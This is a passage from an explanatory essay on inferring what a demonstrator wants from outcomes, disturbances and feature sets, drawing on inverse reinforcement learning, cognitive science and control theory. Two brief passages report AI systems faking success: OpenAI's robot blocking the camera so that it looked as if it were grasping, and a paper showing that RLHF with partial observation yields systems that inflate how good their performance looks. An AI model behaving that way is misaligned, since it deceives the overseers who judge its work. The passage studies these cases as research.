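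Seeing the same result many times does not always reveal the goal, because a demonstrator who would accept any of several results may produce the most convenient one every time. MacDermott and colleagues computed the best policies for reaching a goal region in a small grid, and widened the region from one square to four. The policies led to the nearest squares of the region. The score for the true goal fell as the region widened, but a narrower goal covering only the nearest squares still predicted the behaviour well.

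When someone's choices fit both a broad and a narrow goal, infants lean towards the broad one. In *Will any doll do?* (Spaepen and Spelke, 2007), 12-month-olds watched a woman reach for one of two toys until the infants lost interest. The experimenters then measured how long the infants looked at reaches for each toy, since infants tend to look longer at what they do not expect. When the woman had been choosing a truck over a doll, the infants looked longer if she then reached for the doll, even after both toys had been replaced with a different truck and a different doll. But when she had always chosen the same one of two dolls, or of two trucks, they looked no longer if she switched to the other. A separate test showed that infants could tell these toys apart. The infants seem to have assumed that the woman wanted any doll or any truck, although her choices fitted the goal of getting one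 particular toy just as well.

Adults can often use context to decide whether someone wants a particular object or any object of its type. Spaepen and Spelke point out that someone reaching for a toothbrush at a bathroom sink probably wants that particular one, while someone reaching for one in a shop would accept any other of the same type. But this requires knowing what sinks and shops are for. An observer who knows much less than the demonstrator will often lack this kind of knowledge, and will have little basis for choosing between the narrow and broad readings of the demonstrator's results.

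*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* concludes from such cases that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a score shows only how well a formal model fits the system. It is right about scores, and MacDermott and colleagues say that theirs may change when the observer replaces a yes-or-no variable with a finer one. But an experimenter can test whether the mouse's goal is this piece of cheese or any cheese by swapping the piece for another and seeing whether the mouse goes for it. Nested goals fit the same outcomes only in situations where they favour the same behaviour, so an observer can separate them by finding a situation where they favour different behaviour.

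Experiments on rats routinely test which features of an outcome the animal is pursuing. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes a procedure in which an animal learns two actions that earn different foods, such as pressing a lever for pellets and pulling a chain for sugar solution. The experimenter then lets it eat one of the foods until it is full. *A thalamocortical circuit for updating action-outcome associations* (2019) reports a version with two levers, in which rats then strongly preferred the lever for the other food, although neither lever delivered anything during the test. A rat that merely wanted food would have had no reason to prefer either lever.

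The same approach works on a language model. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had an agent built on the model GPT-OSS-20B cross a grid to a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent picked up the key and reached the square in every run. Its goal could have been to reach the square, or more narrowly to reach it with the key. When the researchers removed the door, the agent picked up the key in only 17 per cent of runs, so collecting it was mostly a means of reaching the square. But the key still affected where the agent went. Three quarters of its mistaken moves took it towards the key, and when two equally short routes led to the square and a useless key lay on one of them, it collected the key in 67 per cent of runs.

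Arghal and colleagues cite a 2016 result by Amin and Singh showing that, under strong assumptions, an observer who designs the situations an agent faces can in principle identify the agent's goal. The agent must pursue its goal optimally and generalize perfectly to new situations, and the observer must be able to see everything relevant. Arghal and colleagues doubt that language model agents meet these conditions. The observer must also think of a distinction before testing it, and be able to create a situation where it matters.

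Some questions about what counts as the outcome may have no answer. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* asks whether gaining the legal rights to the cheese would satisfy a mouse that wants to obtain it. A mouse has no concept of legal rights, so its goal probably neither includes nor excludes them. This makes the goal partly vague, but if the mouse ignores every replacement piece, "this piece" still describes its goal better than "any piece". The paper accepts that measures of goal-directedness can be useful in practice, and asks researchers to state the assumptions behind them.

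It is harder to tell a goal from a step towards it. The mouse might want the cheese for its own sake or only to stave off hunger. MacDermott and colleagues proved that if a system's decisions can affect a later result only through an earlier one, the system scores at least as high for the earlier result as for the later one. The score therefore cannot show that the mouse ultimately wants to stave off hunger. Willett and colleagues describe a similar hierarchy in their task, where the volunteer pulled on the band to keep the knot over the dot, and kept it there to follow the instructions. A learner who copies the intermediate result will do well as long as it still leads to the final one.

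### Features the observer cannot detect

The viewers of the rubber-band video could at least see the knot. An observer may instead lack any means of detecting a feature that matters to the demonstrator. Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, measure how much harm this can do. They assume that the demonstrator's reward is a weighted sum of features,

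R(s) = w · φ(s),

where φ(s) lists the features of state s and w lists their weights, scaled to have length 1. The learner sees only Aφ(s), where the matrix A leaves out some features or blends several into one. Haug and colleagues define the teaching risk as

ρ = max w · v, over all v with Av = 0 and ‖v‖ ≤ 1.

If Av = 0, the learner cannot detect a change of v in the features. The teaching risk is therefore the largest difference in true reward that an undetectable change of length 1 can make. It is 0 if undetectable changes never matter to the demonstrator, and 1 if everything the demonstrator cares about is undetectable.

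Suppose a chemist makes a drug, and an apprentice who cannot follow the synthesis tries to get the same result by another route. The chemist gives yield a weight of 0.6 and purity a weight of 0.8. The apprentice can weigh the product but cannot test its purity, so A = (1 0). The apprentice therefore cannot detect changes in purity alone. A one-unit change in purity is worth 0.8 to the chemist, so the teaching risk is 0.8.

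Suppose the chemist's product scores 6 for yield and 8 for purity, so it is worth 0.6 × 6 + 0.8 × 8 = 10. The apprentice finds a route that also scores 6 for yield but 0 for purity. By the apprentice's measurements this is a perfect match, but it is worth only 3.6. The loss of 6.4 is the teaching risk, 0.8, times the distance between the two results, 8. Haug and colleagues proved that the loss is at most the teaching risk times this distance if the learner matches every feature it can detect. If the match is approximate, they add a term to the bound that grows with the mismatch.

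The apprentice might notice that something is missing. Suppose chemistry forces a trade-off, so that the squares of the two scores cannot add up to more than 100. Yield 6 and purity 8 is then the best possible result for the chemist. But a yield of 10 was also possible, so to the apprentice the chemist appears to be pursuing neither a high yield nor a low one. Haug and colleagues proved more generally that if the teaching risk is above zero and the set of achievable results has a smooth boundary, the demonstrator's best behaviour looks suboptimal under every reward function the learner can express, except complete indifference. A skilled demonstrator who keeps falling short on everything the observer measures may therefore care about something the observer doesn't measure. The observer can use this clue only if they know which results are achievable. An apprentice who does not know that a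 yield of 10 is possible will assume that 6 was the highest yield the chemist could get.

Demonstrating the best behaviour can be a mistake. Haug and colleagues describe a row of five cells with rewards of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, and a learner who can tell only whether the agent is in the middle cell. The best policy is to go right and alternate between the last two cells, but the learner cannot distinguish this from going left and alternating between the two worst cells. A teacher who knows this would do better to alternate between the middle cell and the one with reward 0.5, because the mirror image of that policy loses less reward.

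The other remedy is to give the learner new features, for example by installing a sensor. Haug and colleagues tested a procedure that always adds whichever available feature most lowers the teaching risk. In simulated grids, it consistently beat adding features at random. Learners often performed well even when their teaching risk was fairly high, so the guaranteed limit on the loss is pessimistic for typical cases. But calculating the risk requires the true weights w, which the observer is trying to find out. The procedure is therefore much more useful to a demonstrator who wants to teach and knows what the learner can detect than to an observer working alone.

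### Apparent outcomes

Sometimes the observer measures the right feature incorrectly. In OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), people trained a robot to grasp objects by judging its behaviour from camera images. The robot learned to place its manipulator between the camera and an object without grasping it, which looked like a grasp in the images. OpenAI's researchers dealt with this by adding thick white lines to the image as visual cues.

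An observer who saw only the original images would have inferred that the robot's goal was to grasp the object. The same images also fit a different goal, which is for the image to show the object in the robot's grip. One picture from the side would be enough to distinguish these goals, while more images from the same camera would continue to fit both.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study this problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. They prove that when the judges see only part of what happens, training is guaranteed under some conditions to produce a system that makes its performance look better than it is, takes excessive trouble to make a good impression, or both. They also consider a learner that knows what the judges could see and takes this into account. In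 some cases, this learner can infer from the judgements how much the judges value every possible course of events, up to a constant. In other realistic cases, an ambiguity remains that no amount of feedback can remove.

The demonstrator can also be acting on how things look rather than how they are. Willett and colleagues found that their model fitted the volunteer's pen movements better if its target for the knot was slightly to one side of the dot, which reduced the typical error from 7 to 3 per cent of the pen's range. They realized that the volunteer was looking at the board from an angle and keeping the knot where it seemed to be over the dot. An observer who measured the knot's true position would have found a small but consistent miss, and might have inferred that the volunteer was aiming beside the dot.

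The thermostat set to 20 °C is a simpler case, because it responds only to the temperature at its sensor. If the sensor is next to a draughty window, the thermostat will keep the sensor at 20 °C and the rest of the room too warm. An observer who reads the temperature off the thermostat's own display will wrongly conclude that it keeps the room at 20 °C. An observer with a second thermometer across the room can see that the two readings differ and that the thermostat holds only the first one steady. The difference matters to someone who wants to copy the result, because putting the sensor in a warm cupboard would also produce a steady reading of 20 °C.

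## Scoring candidate goals against outcomes

In the worked example, the outcome-based observer assumed that a demonstrator who wanted A would reach it 95 per cent of the time, and that one who wanted B would still reach A 10 per cent of the time. An observer can estimate such figures without simulating a plan, for example by counting the end states that satisfy each goal, measuring how often the same results occur without the demonstrator, or estimating how many random ways of behaving would do as well.

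Suppose a machine pushes a marble around a tray and leaves it in one of 64 hollows, in eight rows of eight. The observer sees where the marble ends up but can't make sense of the machine's movements. Goal A is to leave the marble anywhere in the lower left quarter of the tray, which has 16 hollows. Goal B is to leave it in one of the four hollows at the outer corner of that quarter. In each of five runs, the marble ends up in one of those four, which satisfies both goals.

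### Why repeated success favours narrow goals

The simplest method assumes that the demonstrator always succeeds and has no favourites among the end states that satisfy its goal. Then

P(outcome | goal) = 1 / (number of end states that satisfy the goal),

and any goal that an outcome fails to satisfy drops out. Each run has a probability of 1/4 if the goal is B and 1/16 if it is A, so each run favours B by 4 to 1. Five runs favour B by 4⁵, or 1,024 to 1. Cognitive scientists call this the size principle. A machine that would accept any of 16 hollows could hit the same corner five times running, but only by a large coincidence.

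The 12-month-olds in Spaepen and Spelke's study did not reason this way. After seeing a woman repeatedly choose the same doll, they did not expect her to choose that particular doll again. Such caution can be sensible, because if the machine starts each run beside the corner, it may leave the marble there every time even though any hollow in the quarter would satisfy its goal. An observer who started with even odds would then favor the wrong goal by 1,024 to 1.

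The size principle also favors ever narrower goals, as long as they fit the observed outcomes. If the marble has landed in only two of the four corner hollows, the goal of landing in one of those two is favored over B by 2⁵, or 32 to 1. After a single run, the best-scoring goal is always to produce exactly the result that occurred.

Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, give a version that allows for failures. Their goals are yes-or-no properties of a whole demonstration, such as reaching a yellow tile without touching a red one. If s is how often the demonstrator satisfies the goal and r is how often random actions would, the probability of a demonstration is

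P(demonstration | goal) = P(demonstration at random) × s / r if it satisfies the goal, and

P(demonstration | goal) = P(demonstration at random) × (1 − s) / (1 − r) if it does not.

The formula comes from the principle of maximum entropy, which selects the distribution with success rate s that assumes the least about how the demonstrator behaves. The probability of producing the demonstration by acting at random is the same for every goal and cancels, so the observer needs only s and r. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues set s to the share of demonstrations that satisfied the goal, and exclude goals at which the demonstrator did worse than chance.

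If random actions are equally likely to leave the marble in any hollow, r is 1/4 for A and 1/16 for B. Five corner results again favour B by 1,024 to 1. If one of the five marbles lands elsewhere in the quarter, B still leads by 5.6 to 1, but if two do, A leads by 6.4 to 1. A miss no longer eliminates a goal, but the method still favours narrow goals. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues proved that if several nested goals fit the same demonstrations, the narrowest always scores highest.

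They take advantage of this by fixing the list of candidates beforehand. In their experiment, a robot in a grid world already knew that it should reach a recharging tile and avoid lava. Five demonstrations were meant to teach it not to recharge while wet. The method found this rule among 930 candidates in about 95 seconds, after calculating the random success rate of only 172. Because these goals apply to the whole demonstration, they can include a condition on the route that the final position would not reveal.

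Calculating r requires a model of the world but not of the demonstrator's choices. If the observer's map is missing a road, the random success rates will be wrong. This matters less for nested goals than the planning-based errors did, because random actions can't satisfy the narrower goal more often than the broader one on any map. When both goals fit every demonstration, the error can exaggerate the margin between them but cannot reverse their order. It can reverse the order of two goals that are not nested.

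### Results that would have happened anyway

Counting hollows treats them all as equally likely destinations for a marble that nobody is steering. A more general method compares each result with the baseline distribution. Yudkowsky's essay *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) does this with a quantity measured in bits:

optimization power = log₂(1 / share of outcomes at least as good as the one achieved).

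The observer needs a ranking of the outcomes and a measure of how much of the space each one takes up. If the number of outcomes is finite, the observer can count them. Reaching A's quarter scores log₂(64/16), or 2 bits, if A is the goal, and reaching the corner scores log₂(64/4), or 4 bits, if B is the goal. Over five runs B leads by 10 bits, which is 1,024 to 1 again. On a level tray, optimization power is the size principle expressed in bits. It can also handle goals that can be met to different degrees. In an example from *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), achieving the second-best of eight outcomes scores 2 bits.

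The two methods give different results when some outcomes are more likely than others at baseline. Suppose the tray slopes so that, with the machine off, the marble rolls into one of the four corner hollows half the time and is otherwise equally likely to stop in any of the other 60. The baseline probability is now 0.5 for B and 0.6 for A. If a machine with a given goal leaves the marble in each hollow that satisfies the goal in proportion to that hollow's baseline probability, each corner result favours B by a factor of only 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and five favour it by about 2.5 to 1. If the tray is so steep that the marble always rolls into the corner, both goals score 0 bits and the results favour neither.

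An outcome that would have happened anyway is no evidence for or against any candidate goal, because every goal predicts it equally well. The machine's goal may still be to get the marble into the corner, and it may be doing nothing precisely because the slope is already taking the marble there. The same calculation answers the pinball objection, since a ball that drops into the hole whenever nobody interferes scores 0 bits.

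An observer can measure this baseline by switching the machine off and watching the tray. This requires no understanding of the machine, so a capability gap does not affect the measurement.

With enough runs, the observer does not even need a list of candidate goals. If p(s) is how often the demonstrator's runs end in state s, and q(s) is how often state s occurs in the baseline, the inferred utility of the state is

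u(s) = log₂(p(s) / q(s)).

If a demonstrator with utility u makes each state more or less frequent by a factor proportional to 2ᵘ, then taking the logarithm of that factor recovers u up to a constant. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* discusses a related result by John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher. Any utility function u over finitely many outcomes defines a target distribution with probabilities proportional to 2ᵘ. Maximizing expected utility is then the same as making the results fit that target as closely as possible, as measured by cross-entropy.

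Suppose the machine runs 100 times and leaves the marble in the corner 80 times, elsewhere in the quarter 15 times, and outside the quarter 5 times.

| Where the marble ends up | Runs | Baseline, level tray | u, level tray | Baseline, sloping tray | u, sloping tray |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Corner | 80 | 6.25% | 3.7 | 50% | 0.7 |
| Rest of the quarter | 15 | 18.75% | −0.3 | 10% | 0.6 |
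| Rest of the tray | 5 | 75% | −3.9 | 40% | −3.0 |

Only the differences between utilities matter. On the level tray, the corner's utility is 4 higher than that of the rest of the quarter, so the machine's goal seems to be the corner. On the sloping tray, the difference is only 0.1, so the same 100 results suggest that the goal is the quarter and that the slope accounts for the preference within it. If the machine's results matched the baseline exactly, every utility would be 0.

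The log ratio needs a lot of data. After five runs, most of the 64 hollows are still empty and the formula gives each of them a utility of minus infinity, so the observer has to group states together, as in the table. In larger problems, a classifier can estimate the ratio instead. *f-IRL* (2020) describes how to train one to tell states that an expert visited from states that the learner visited. If the ideal classifier gives a state a probability D of coming from the expert, the state is D/(1 − D) times as frequent in the expert's behaviour as in the learner's. The baseline in this method is the learner's current behaviour, which changes as it learns. *On the Performance of Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2012) mentions a family of algorithms that use something closer to a fixed baseline. They measure how far an optimal policy departs from the system's passive dynamics,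 meaning how the system would evolve without control.

A high log ratio can reflect strong preference or great skill. A clumsy machine with a strong preference for the corner may leave the same record as a precise one with a slight preference for it. This ambiguity matters when measuring an optimizer's power, but less when an observer only wants to know which results the demonstrator favours. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* rejects Wentworth's approach as a measure of power because doubling all the utilities doubles the measured power.

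A reader of Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that optimization power depends on the probability of doing *at least* as well as the observed result, whereas Bayes' rule needs the probability of that exact result, with and without an optimizer. If every candidate optimizer would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result is evidence against optimization, even though random processes would rarely do so well. A capability gap makes such cases common. If Kasparov draws with a beginner, he has done better than someone moving at random probably would, but the draw is poor evidence that he was trying to win.

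The choice of baseline is also disputed. *How to measure optimisation power* asks what "a million random tries" means. For the tray, it could mean choosing hollows at random, pushing the marble at random or running random programs on the machine. Most random pushes might leave the marble close to where it started, in which case reaching the corner is worth many more bits than counting hollows suggests. One reader of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* argued that working out the default distribution is the entire problem, since it amounts to knowing why a taco is easier to get in Berkeley than in a desert. This is too pessimistic for the tray, because the observer can switch the machine off. But nobody can rerun a country's economy without its central bank, so the baseline there is as uncertain as the bank's goal.

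### Weighing success against complexity

An observer using any of these scores can still invent a goal to fit the results. Yudkowsky asks how anyone can tell that a random-looking string of 30 coin flips was not exactly what some mind wanted. If that string was the goal, achieving it represents 30 bits of optimization power, since only one string in 2³⁰ satisfies it. But specifying the goal also takes 30 bits, so assuming that goal explains nothing. Yudkowsky's test is whether stating what a mind wants, and how powerful it is, shortens the total description of what the observer sees.

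A measure due to the AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy makes this precise. It comes from a theory that Kosoy and Appel, in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, developed for reasoning about which computations the physical universe is running. Gillen and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Goals in the World Model*, adapted it into a method for inferring a person's values. Given a policy and a candidate goal, the score is

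g = −log₂(share of random policies that do at least as well by that goal).

The observer then weighs the score against K, the length in bits of the shortest description of the goal:

P(goal | policy) ∝ 2^(g − K).

Suppose a random policy is equally likely to leave the marble in any hollow, and the machine's policy always leaves it in the corner. A quarter of random policies satisfy A, so the machine scores 2 bits for A. One in 16 satisfies B, so it scores 4 bits for B. B therefore wins only if it takes fewer than 2 extra bits to describe.

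That is a much smaller lead than the size principle gave, because Kosoy's measure scores the policy and not each run. If a given policy always produces the same result in the same situation, repeating the situation adds no evidence, but varying it does. In five situations where a random policy's results are independent of each other, one random policy in 1,024 would satisfy A every time and about one in a million would satisfy B, so B would again lead by 10 bits. That lead would still be too small if B were an arbitrary set of four hollows. There are 1,820 ways to pick four hollows from A's 16, so naming one set takes about 11 extra bits. To win, B must be easy to describe, like a corner.

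Unlike the size principle, the measure requires the observer to know what the demonstrator would do in situations that have not come up. Gillen and colleagues planned to get this from an AI system's world model, the part that predicts what will happen, which would also predict the demonstrator's behaviour. The method doesn't need an account of why the demonstrator behaves that way, and it handles mistakes sensibly. Irrational behaviour lowers the demonstrator's score for the true goal, but usually by less than the penalty for adding exceptions to the goal until the behaviour looks perfect.

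The formula assumes that each extra bit of skill makes a goal twice as likely. This follows from Bayes' rule if every level of skill is equally probable beforehand, and in that special case the derivation also answers the objection about tail probabilities. Gillen and colleagues acknowledge that for people the likelihood should rise with skill and then fall, since people are intelligent but not perfect. An observer facing a much stronger demonstrator would expect the peak at a higher level of skill, but might have little idea how much higher.

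One objection Gillen and colleagues discuss to their own proposal is that a search for skilled agents with simple goals might find chess programs, evolution and "thermometers" (presumably thermostats) before it found any person, because these have higher scores and simpler goals. They would therefore need a very reliable classifier to pick out the person first. Identifying the right body would not fully solve the problem, because a healthy human body holds its temperature near 37 °C in almost any weather, and "stay at 37 °C" is far shorter than any description of what the person values.

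They also doubt that one bit of simplicity should count the same as one bit of skill, and suggest finding the right balance by testing the method on simple agents whose goals are known. The choice of prior is harder to settle because K depends on the language in which the observer describes goals. A world model whose concepts differ from human ones could give strange goals short descriptions and ordinary goals long ones. In the tray example, the values of K in a language that has a word for corners and one that lists coordinates could easily differ by more than the 2 bits that decide between A and B. Gillen and colleagues had run only a toy version, with very small sets of goals, policies and environments, so they had no evidence about which prior would work for people.

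Some such prior seems unavoidable, though. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, define goals almost as an outcome-based observer would. Success is an event that may or may not occur at each step, and an agent acts to maximize the probability that it occurs at least once. The observer may attribute to a system any goal and environment that together make the system's behaviour optimal. The attributed environment is the one the system supposedly believes it is in, which makes this approach more permissive than inverse reinforcement learning, where the observer takes the real environment as given.

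McGregor and colleagues prove that every system has at least one such interpretation, though it may be trivial. If the system's behaviour is deterministic, one interpretation makes that behaviour the only optimal one: the system believes that doing anything else would make success impossible. They suspect that such an interpretation is rarely if ever useful, but their theory cannot rank it below a better one. Kosoy's measure can do so when the behaviour is complicated, because it penalises long goals. Any system scores very high on the goal of doing exactly what it does, but specifying that goal then takes as long as fully describing the behaviour.

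For simple behaviour the penalty doesn't help, since the goal and the description are both short. Yudkowsky's example is a coin that always lands heads. Saying that the coin wants to land heads adds nothing to saying that it always does, so he requires that there be no better description that leaves out optimization. MacDermott and colleagues describe a related 2018 method by Orseau and others, which combines inverse reinforcement learning with a preference for simple goals to estimate whether a system is an agent or a device. The method may well classify a thermostat as a device, but that need not matter to an observer who only wants to know what temperature it maintains.

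The formalism of McGregor and colleagues also shows how the last state can mislead. In one of their examples, a system aims to succeed at least once but can't tell whether it already has. There is a 90 per cent chance that it has, in which case action A would bring a second success. There is a 10 per cent chance that it hasn't, in which case it needs action B. The best choice is always B, because the system's choice affects its goal only if it hasn't yet succeeded. An observer who looked only at what the system achieved after that point would see it miss an easy success nine times out of ten.

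### Recognizing a goal from facts along the way

All these methods wait for a result. Wilken, Cohausz and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Probability Vector Based Goal Recognition*, developed a faster way to recognize a goal in progress. For each candidate goal, their method lists the probability that each fact about the world will become true at some point on the way. It then calculates

score = distance to the goal's list at the start − distance to it now.

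The distance falls when a fact that the list predicts occurs, and rises when the list gave that fact a probability of zero. In the paper's example, an agent in a grid of 25 cells could be heading for either of two corners, with two equally good routes to each. After two steps along a route to the first corner, the distance for that corner falls from 1.87 to 1.73, giving a score of 0.14. The other corner scores lower because no good route to it uses those cells.

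Across 15 standard test domains, this method did better on average than four established ones. Wilken and colleagues measured precision, the chance of getting the true goal when picking at random among the goals a method ranks joint first. After half of the observations, the new method's precision was 0.72 and the best established method's was 0.65. After all the observations, the figures were 0.94 and 0.90. They estimate that with 20 possible goals and 100 observations, the new method would take 1.5 seconds and the others between 5.7 seconds and 54 minutes.

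The method is this fast because it doesn't compute a full plan after every observation. But it still gets the fact probabilities from a simplified planning model, in which actions never undo anything. For each goal, Wilken and colleagues sample ten sets of actions that would help to reach it and count how often each fact appears. The observer must therefore know what every action does. If the driver takes a back street that isn't on any route to the airport on the observer's map, being on that street counts as evidence against the airport. So the method has the closed-road problem even though it doesn't measure how well the driver chose.

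### States the observer thinks impossible

Scores based only on end states avoid that problem for the route, but a similar problem arises for the end states themselves. To count the states that satisfy a goal, the observer must know which of them the demonstrator could have reached. Suppose the machine's arm can reach only the four corner hollows in the quarter. A machine that wanted A would then have to use the corner, so five corner results don't help the observer tell whether it wanted A or B. An observer who thinks all 16 hollows were within reach will wrongly favour B by 1,024 to 1. If instead the arm can reach all 16 and the observer thinks it can reach only four, the observer will ignore good evidence for B.

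Even with a measured baseline, the log ratio will give a low utility to any state that the demonstrator never produces, whether the demonstrator didn't want it or couldn't reach it.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, make the dependence explicit. They treat many kinds of human behaviour as choices from a set of options C, which is often only implied:

P(choice c | reward r) = exp(β·r(c)) / Σ exp(β·r(c′)), with the sum running over every option c′ in C.

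This applies the Boltzmann rule to whole options rather than single moves. The state of a room can also count as a choice. If the shoes by the door are in a neat row, someone preferred that to the other arrangements they could have made. Jeon and colleagues warn that nobody observes an implied set of options directly, so the observer may assume the wrong set and infer the wrong reward.

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, studied what happens when a robot is wrong about which options a person considered. In their example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging made it the only one the shopper noticed. A robot that thinks the shopper also considered a cheaper, larger packet will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

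In the experiments, simulated demonstrators crossed four grid worlds that contained lava. Each demonstrator picked the best route from one set of options, while the observer assumed a different set. Regret is the true reward lost by acting on the observer's inference instead of the inference drawn from the demonstrator's actual set. "The best option" means the best one in either set.

| Options the observer assumes | Is the best option open to the demonstrator? | Mean regret |
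| --- | --- | --- |
| Some real options missing | Yes | 0.04 |
| Some false options added | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some missing and some added | Yes | −0.001 |
| Some false options added | No | 0.23 |
| Some missing and some added | No | 2.06 |

Median regret was zero in every row, so a wrong set often made no difference to what the observer did. The first two rows mirror each other because, as Freedman and colleagues proved, swapping the two sets turns any loss into an equal gain if the demonstrator would make the same choice from either set. So the expected regret is zero when both orders are equally likely.

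In the last row, the highest regret was 24.7. There, the demonstrator may have only bad options and choose the least bad one, which the observer mistakes for the worst of the options it believes were available. In one case, the demonstrator could choose between two long routes through lava and took the one with slightly less lava. The observer believed that shorter routes with less lava were open, so it concluded that the demonstrator liked both lava and long walks, when in fact it disliked both.

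A capability gap can easily lead an observer, who knows less than the demonstrator, to overlook real options and believe in false ones. Suppose a surgeon operates on a patient, and a relative wrongly believes that tablets would have cured the illness just as well. To the relative, the surgeon seems to have passed over a painless cure, and so must have wanted to operate for some other reason. The relative may also never have heard of the alternatives the surgeon did consider.

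Freedman and colleagues left out the case where the demonstrator chooses something the observer thought impossible. They reason that the robot will notice the contradiction and should fall back on some safe behaviour. That is good advice for a household robot watching its owner, but an observer watching a much stronger demonstrator should expect results that seem impossible. If it gave up at each one, it would learn nothing from the most impressive demonstrations. An outcome-based observer can do better by adding the new state to the feasible set and scoring the goals again. It then knows that the original set was too small, but not how many other states are missing.

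They suggest assuming a large set of options, because the worst errors, where the observer infers the opposite of the truth, occur only when the set is missing an option. But a large set can also make a narrow goal look far better supported than it is. In the tray example, if the arm can reach only eight of A's hollows, including the corner, five corner results favour B by 2⁵, or 32 to 1. An observer who assumes the arm can reach all 16 gets 1,024 to 1.

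Past results are a safer guide to what a demonstrator can do. If the same machine once left the marble at the far edge of the quarter while working for a different owner, its arm can evidently reach that far. This evidence is not available for a demonstrator that has only pursued one goal.

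## Changing the situation to see which result persists

If the machine starts every run beside the corner of the tray, more runs will not show whether its goal is the corner or the whole quarter. The observer would learn more by plugging the four corner hollows. If any hollow in the quarter meets the machine's goal, it can use one of the other 12, but if only the corner does, it may try to push out the plugs. Such a change is a disturbance, whether the observer makes it or it happens by chance.

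### The test for the controlled variable

The control theorist William Powers and the psychologist Richard Marken built a formal method on disturbances, the test for the controlled variable. A controlled variable is anything an agent acts to keep at a particular value, as a thermostat does with the temperature at its sensor. Marken (2008), in *Doing Research on Purpose*, gives steps that come down to these:

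1. Guess which variable the agent is controlling.
2. Work out how a disturbance would change that variable if nobody were controlling it.
3. Apply the disturbance and measure the variable.
4. If the variable changes as predicted, the agent is not controlling it. Return to step 1 with a new guess.
5. If it changes much less than predicted, the agent may be controlling it. Try different disturbances until their effects are predictable too.

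In Marken's example, a person has to keep the "size" of a rectangle constant. A computer changes the height, d, and the person adjusts the width, o. "Size" could mean the area, d × o, or the perimeter, 2(d + o).

Suppose the rectangle starts at 4 by 4, so its area and perimeter are both 16. The computer then halves the height to 2. If the person did nothing, the area would fall to 8 and the perimeter to 12. A person who controls area will widen the rectangle to 8, because 2 × 8 = 16. A person who controls perimeter will widen it only to 6, because 2 × (2 + 6) = 16.

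Testing one guess alone can mislead the observer. When the person controls perimeter, the area ends at 12, which is only half the predicted fall, and an observer who had thought only of area might take this for clumsy control of area. Small disturbances are also nearly useless here:

| New height | Width if the person controls area | Width if the person controls perimeter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3.9 | 4.10 | 4.10 |
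| 3 | 5.33 | 5 |
| 2 | 8 | 6 |
| 1 | 16 | 7 |

If the disturbance varies continuously, the observer can calculate a stability score for each candidate:

stability = 1 − (observed variance / variance expected without control).

A score near 1 means something is holding the variable steady, and a score near 0 means nothing is. Area and perimeter tend to rise and fall together, so someone who controls area well can also get a high score for perimeter. The observer should therefore look for the definition of size with the highest score.

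The test can also show that the right goal is missing from the list of candidates. A person who kept the diagonal constant would respond to a height of 2 with a width of about 5.3. The area would then be 10.6 and the perimeter 14.6, so neither would stay at 16. Only ranking the listed candidates would still put perimeter first, because 14.6 is closer to 16.

None of this requires knowing how the person does it. In Marken's model, the person's output o is proportional to the gap between the value they want, r, and the value they perceive, p. The perceived value is the sum of the output and the disturbance:

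o = G(r − p) and p = o + d.

Solving these equations gives

p = Gr/(1 + G) + d/(1 + G).

The gain, G, is how strongly the person reacts to an error. At a gain of 99, a disturbance of 10 moves the variable by only 0.1. The observer only needs to see that the variable moved far less than 10, not to know the gain or how the person produces the corrections. The test gets easier as the demonstrator gets more skilled, because the same disturbance moves the variable less. It is much harder with a clumsy demonstrator, since at a gain of 1 the variable moves by half of every disturbance.

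A person's actions can be a poor guide to their goal. In one of Marken's experiments, a person used a mouse to hold a cursor on a target while a computer pushed the cursor away. The mouse movements correlated at 0.991 with the computer's pushes but at only 0.03 with the cursor's distance from the target, which the person was controlling. An observer who studied the movements would have learned a great deal about the computer's pushes but little about the person's goal. The same thing happened to viewers of the rubber-band video, who saw the picture that the volunteer's corrections left.

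Marken extends the method to shopping. Suppose a shopper wants 10 units of food energy and has £12. A unit of energy costs £1 as bread and £2 as meat, so the shopper buys 8 units of bread and 2 of meat. If the price of bread rises to £1.20, the shopper can only get 10 units by giving up meat and buying only bread. Economists call it Giffen behaviour when people buy more of a product as its price rises. The shopper's total energy stays at 10 units, but an observer who recorded only bread would have to suppose that the shopper likes paying more for it.

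A variable that stays constant under one disturbance may not stay constant under another. Marken discusses a 1995 study of how baseball outfielders catch fly balls, in which a camera on the fielder's shoulder recorded roughly what the fielder saw. The ball flew in a curve, but the fielders ran so that its path looked straight, and the researchers concluded that the fielders were controlling this straightness. In later research, dogs caught Frisbees, and the path in view was no longer straight. The researchers then described it as a series of straight segments. Marken thinks they should have given up the hypothesis, and proposes that a fielder controls how fast the ball rises in view and how far it drifts sideways. A model built on this proposal ran almost exactly as real fielders did in a set of Oxford data. The dog results are weaker evidence than the Oxford data, because a dog and an outfielder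 may not be controlling the same thing.

### Choosing situations that separate goals

Marken's test checks one guess at a time. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked how many situations an observer must set up to recover a complete reward function.

Some ambiguity about an agent's rewards remains after any experiment. The agent behaves the same way if all its rewards double or if every state becomes worth 5 more. An experiment also cannot rule out that the agent is indifferent to everything, because an indifferent agent might do anything. Amin and Singh argue that the first ambiguity is harmless, and they do not require the observer to recognize complete indifference. Observing the agent in new situations can remove all other ambiguity.

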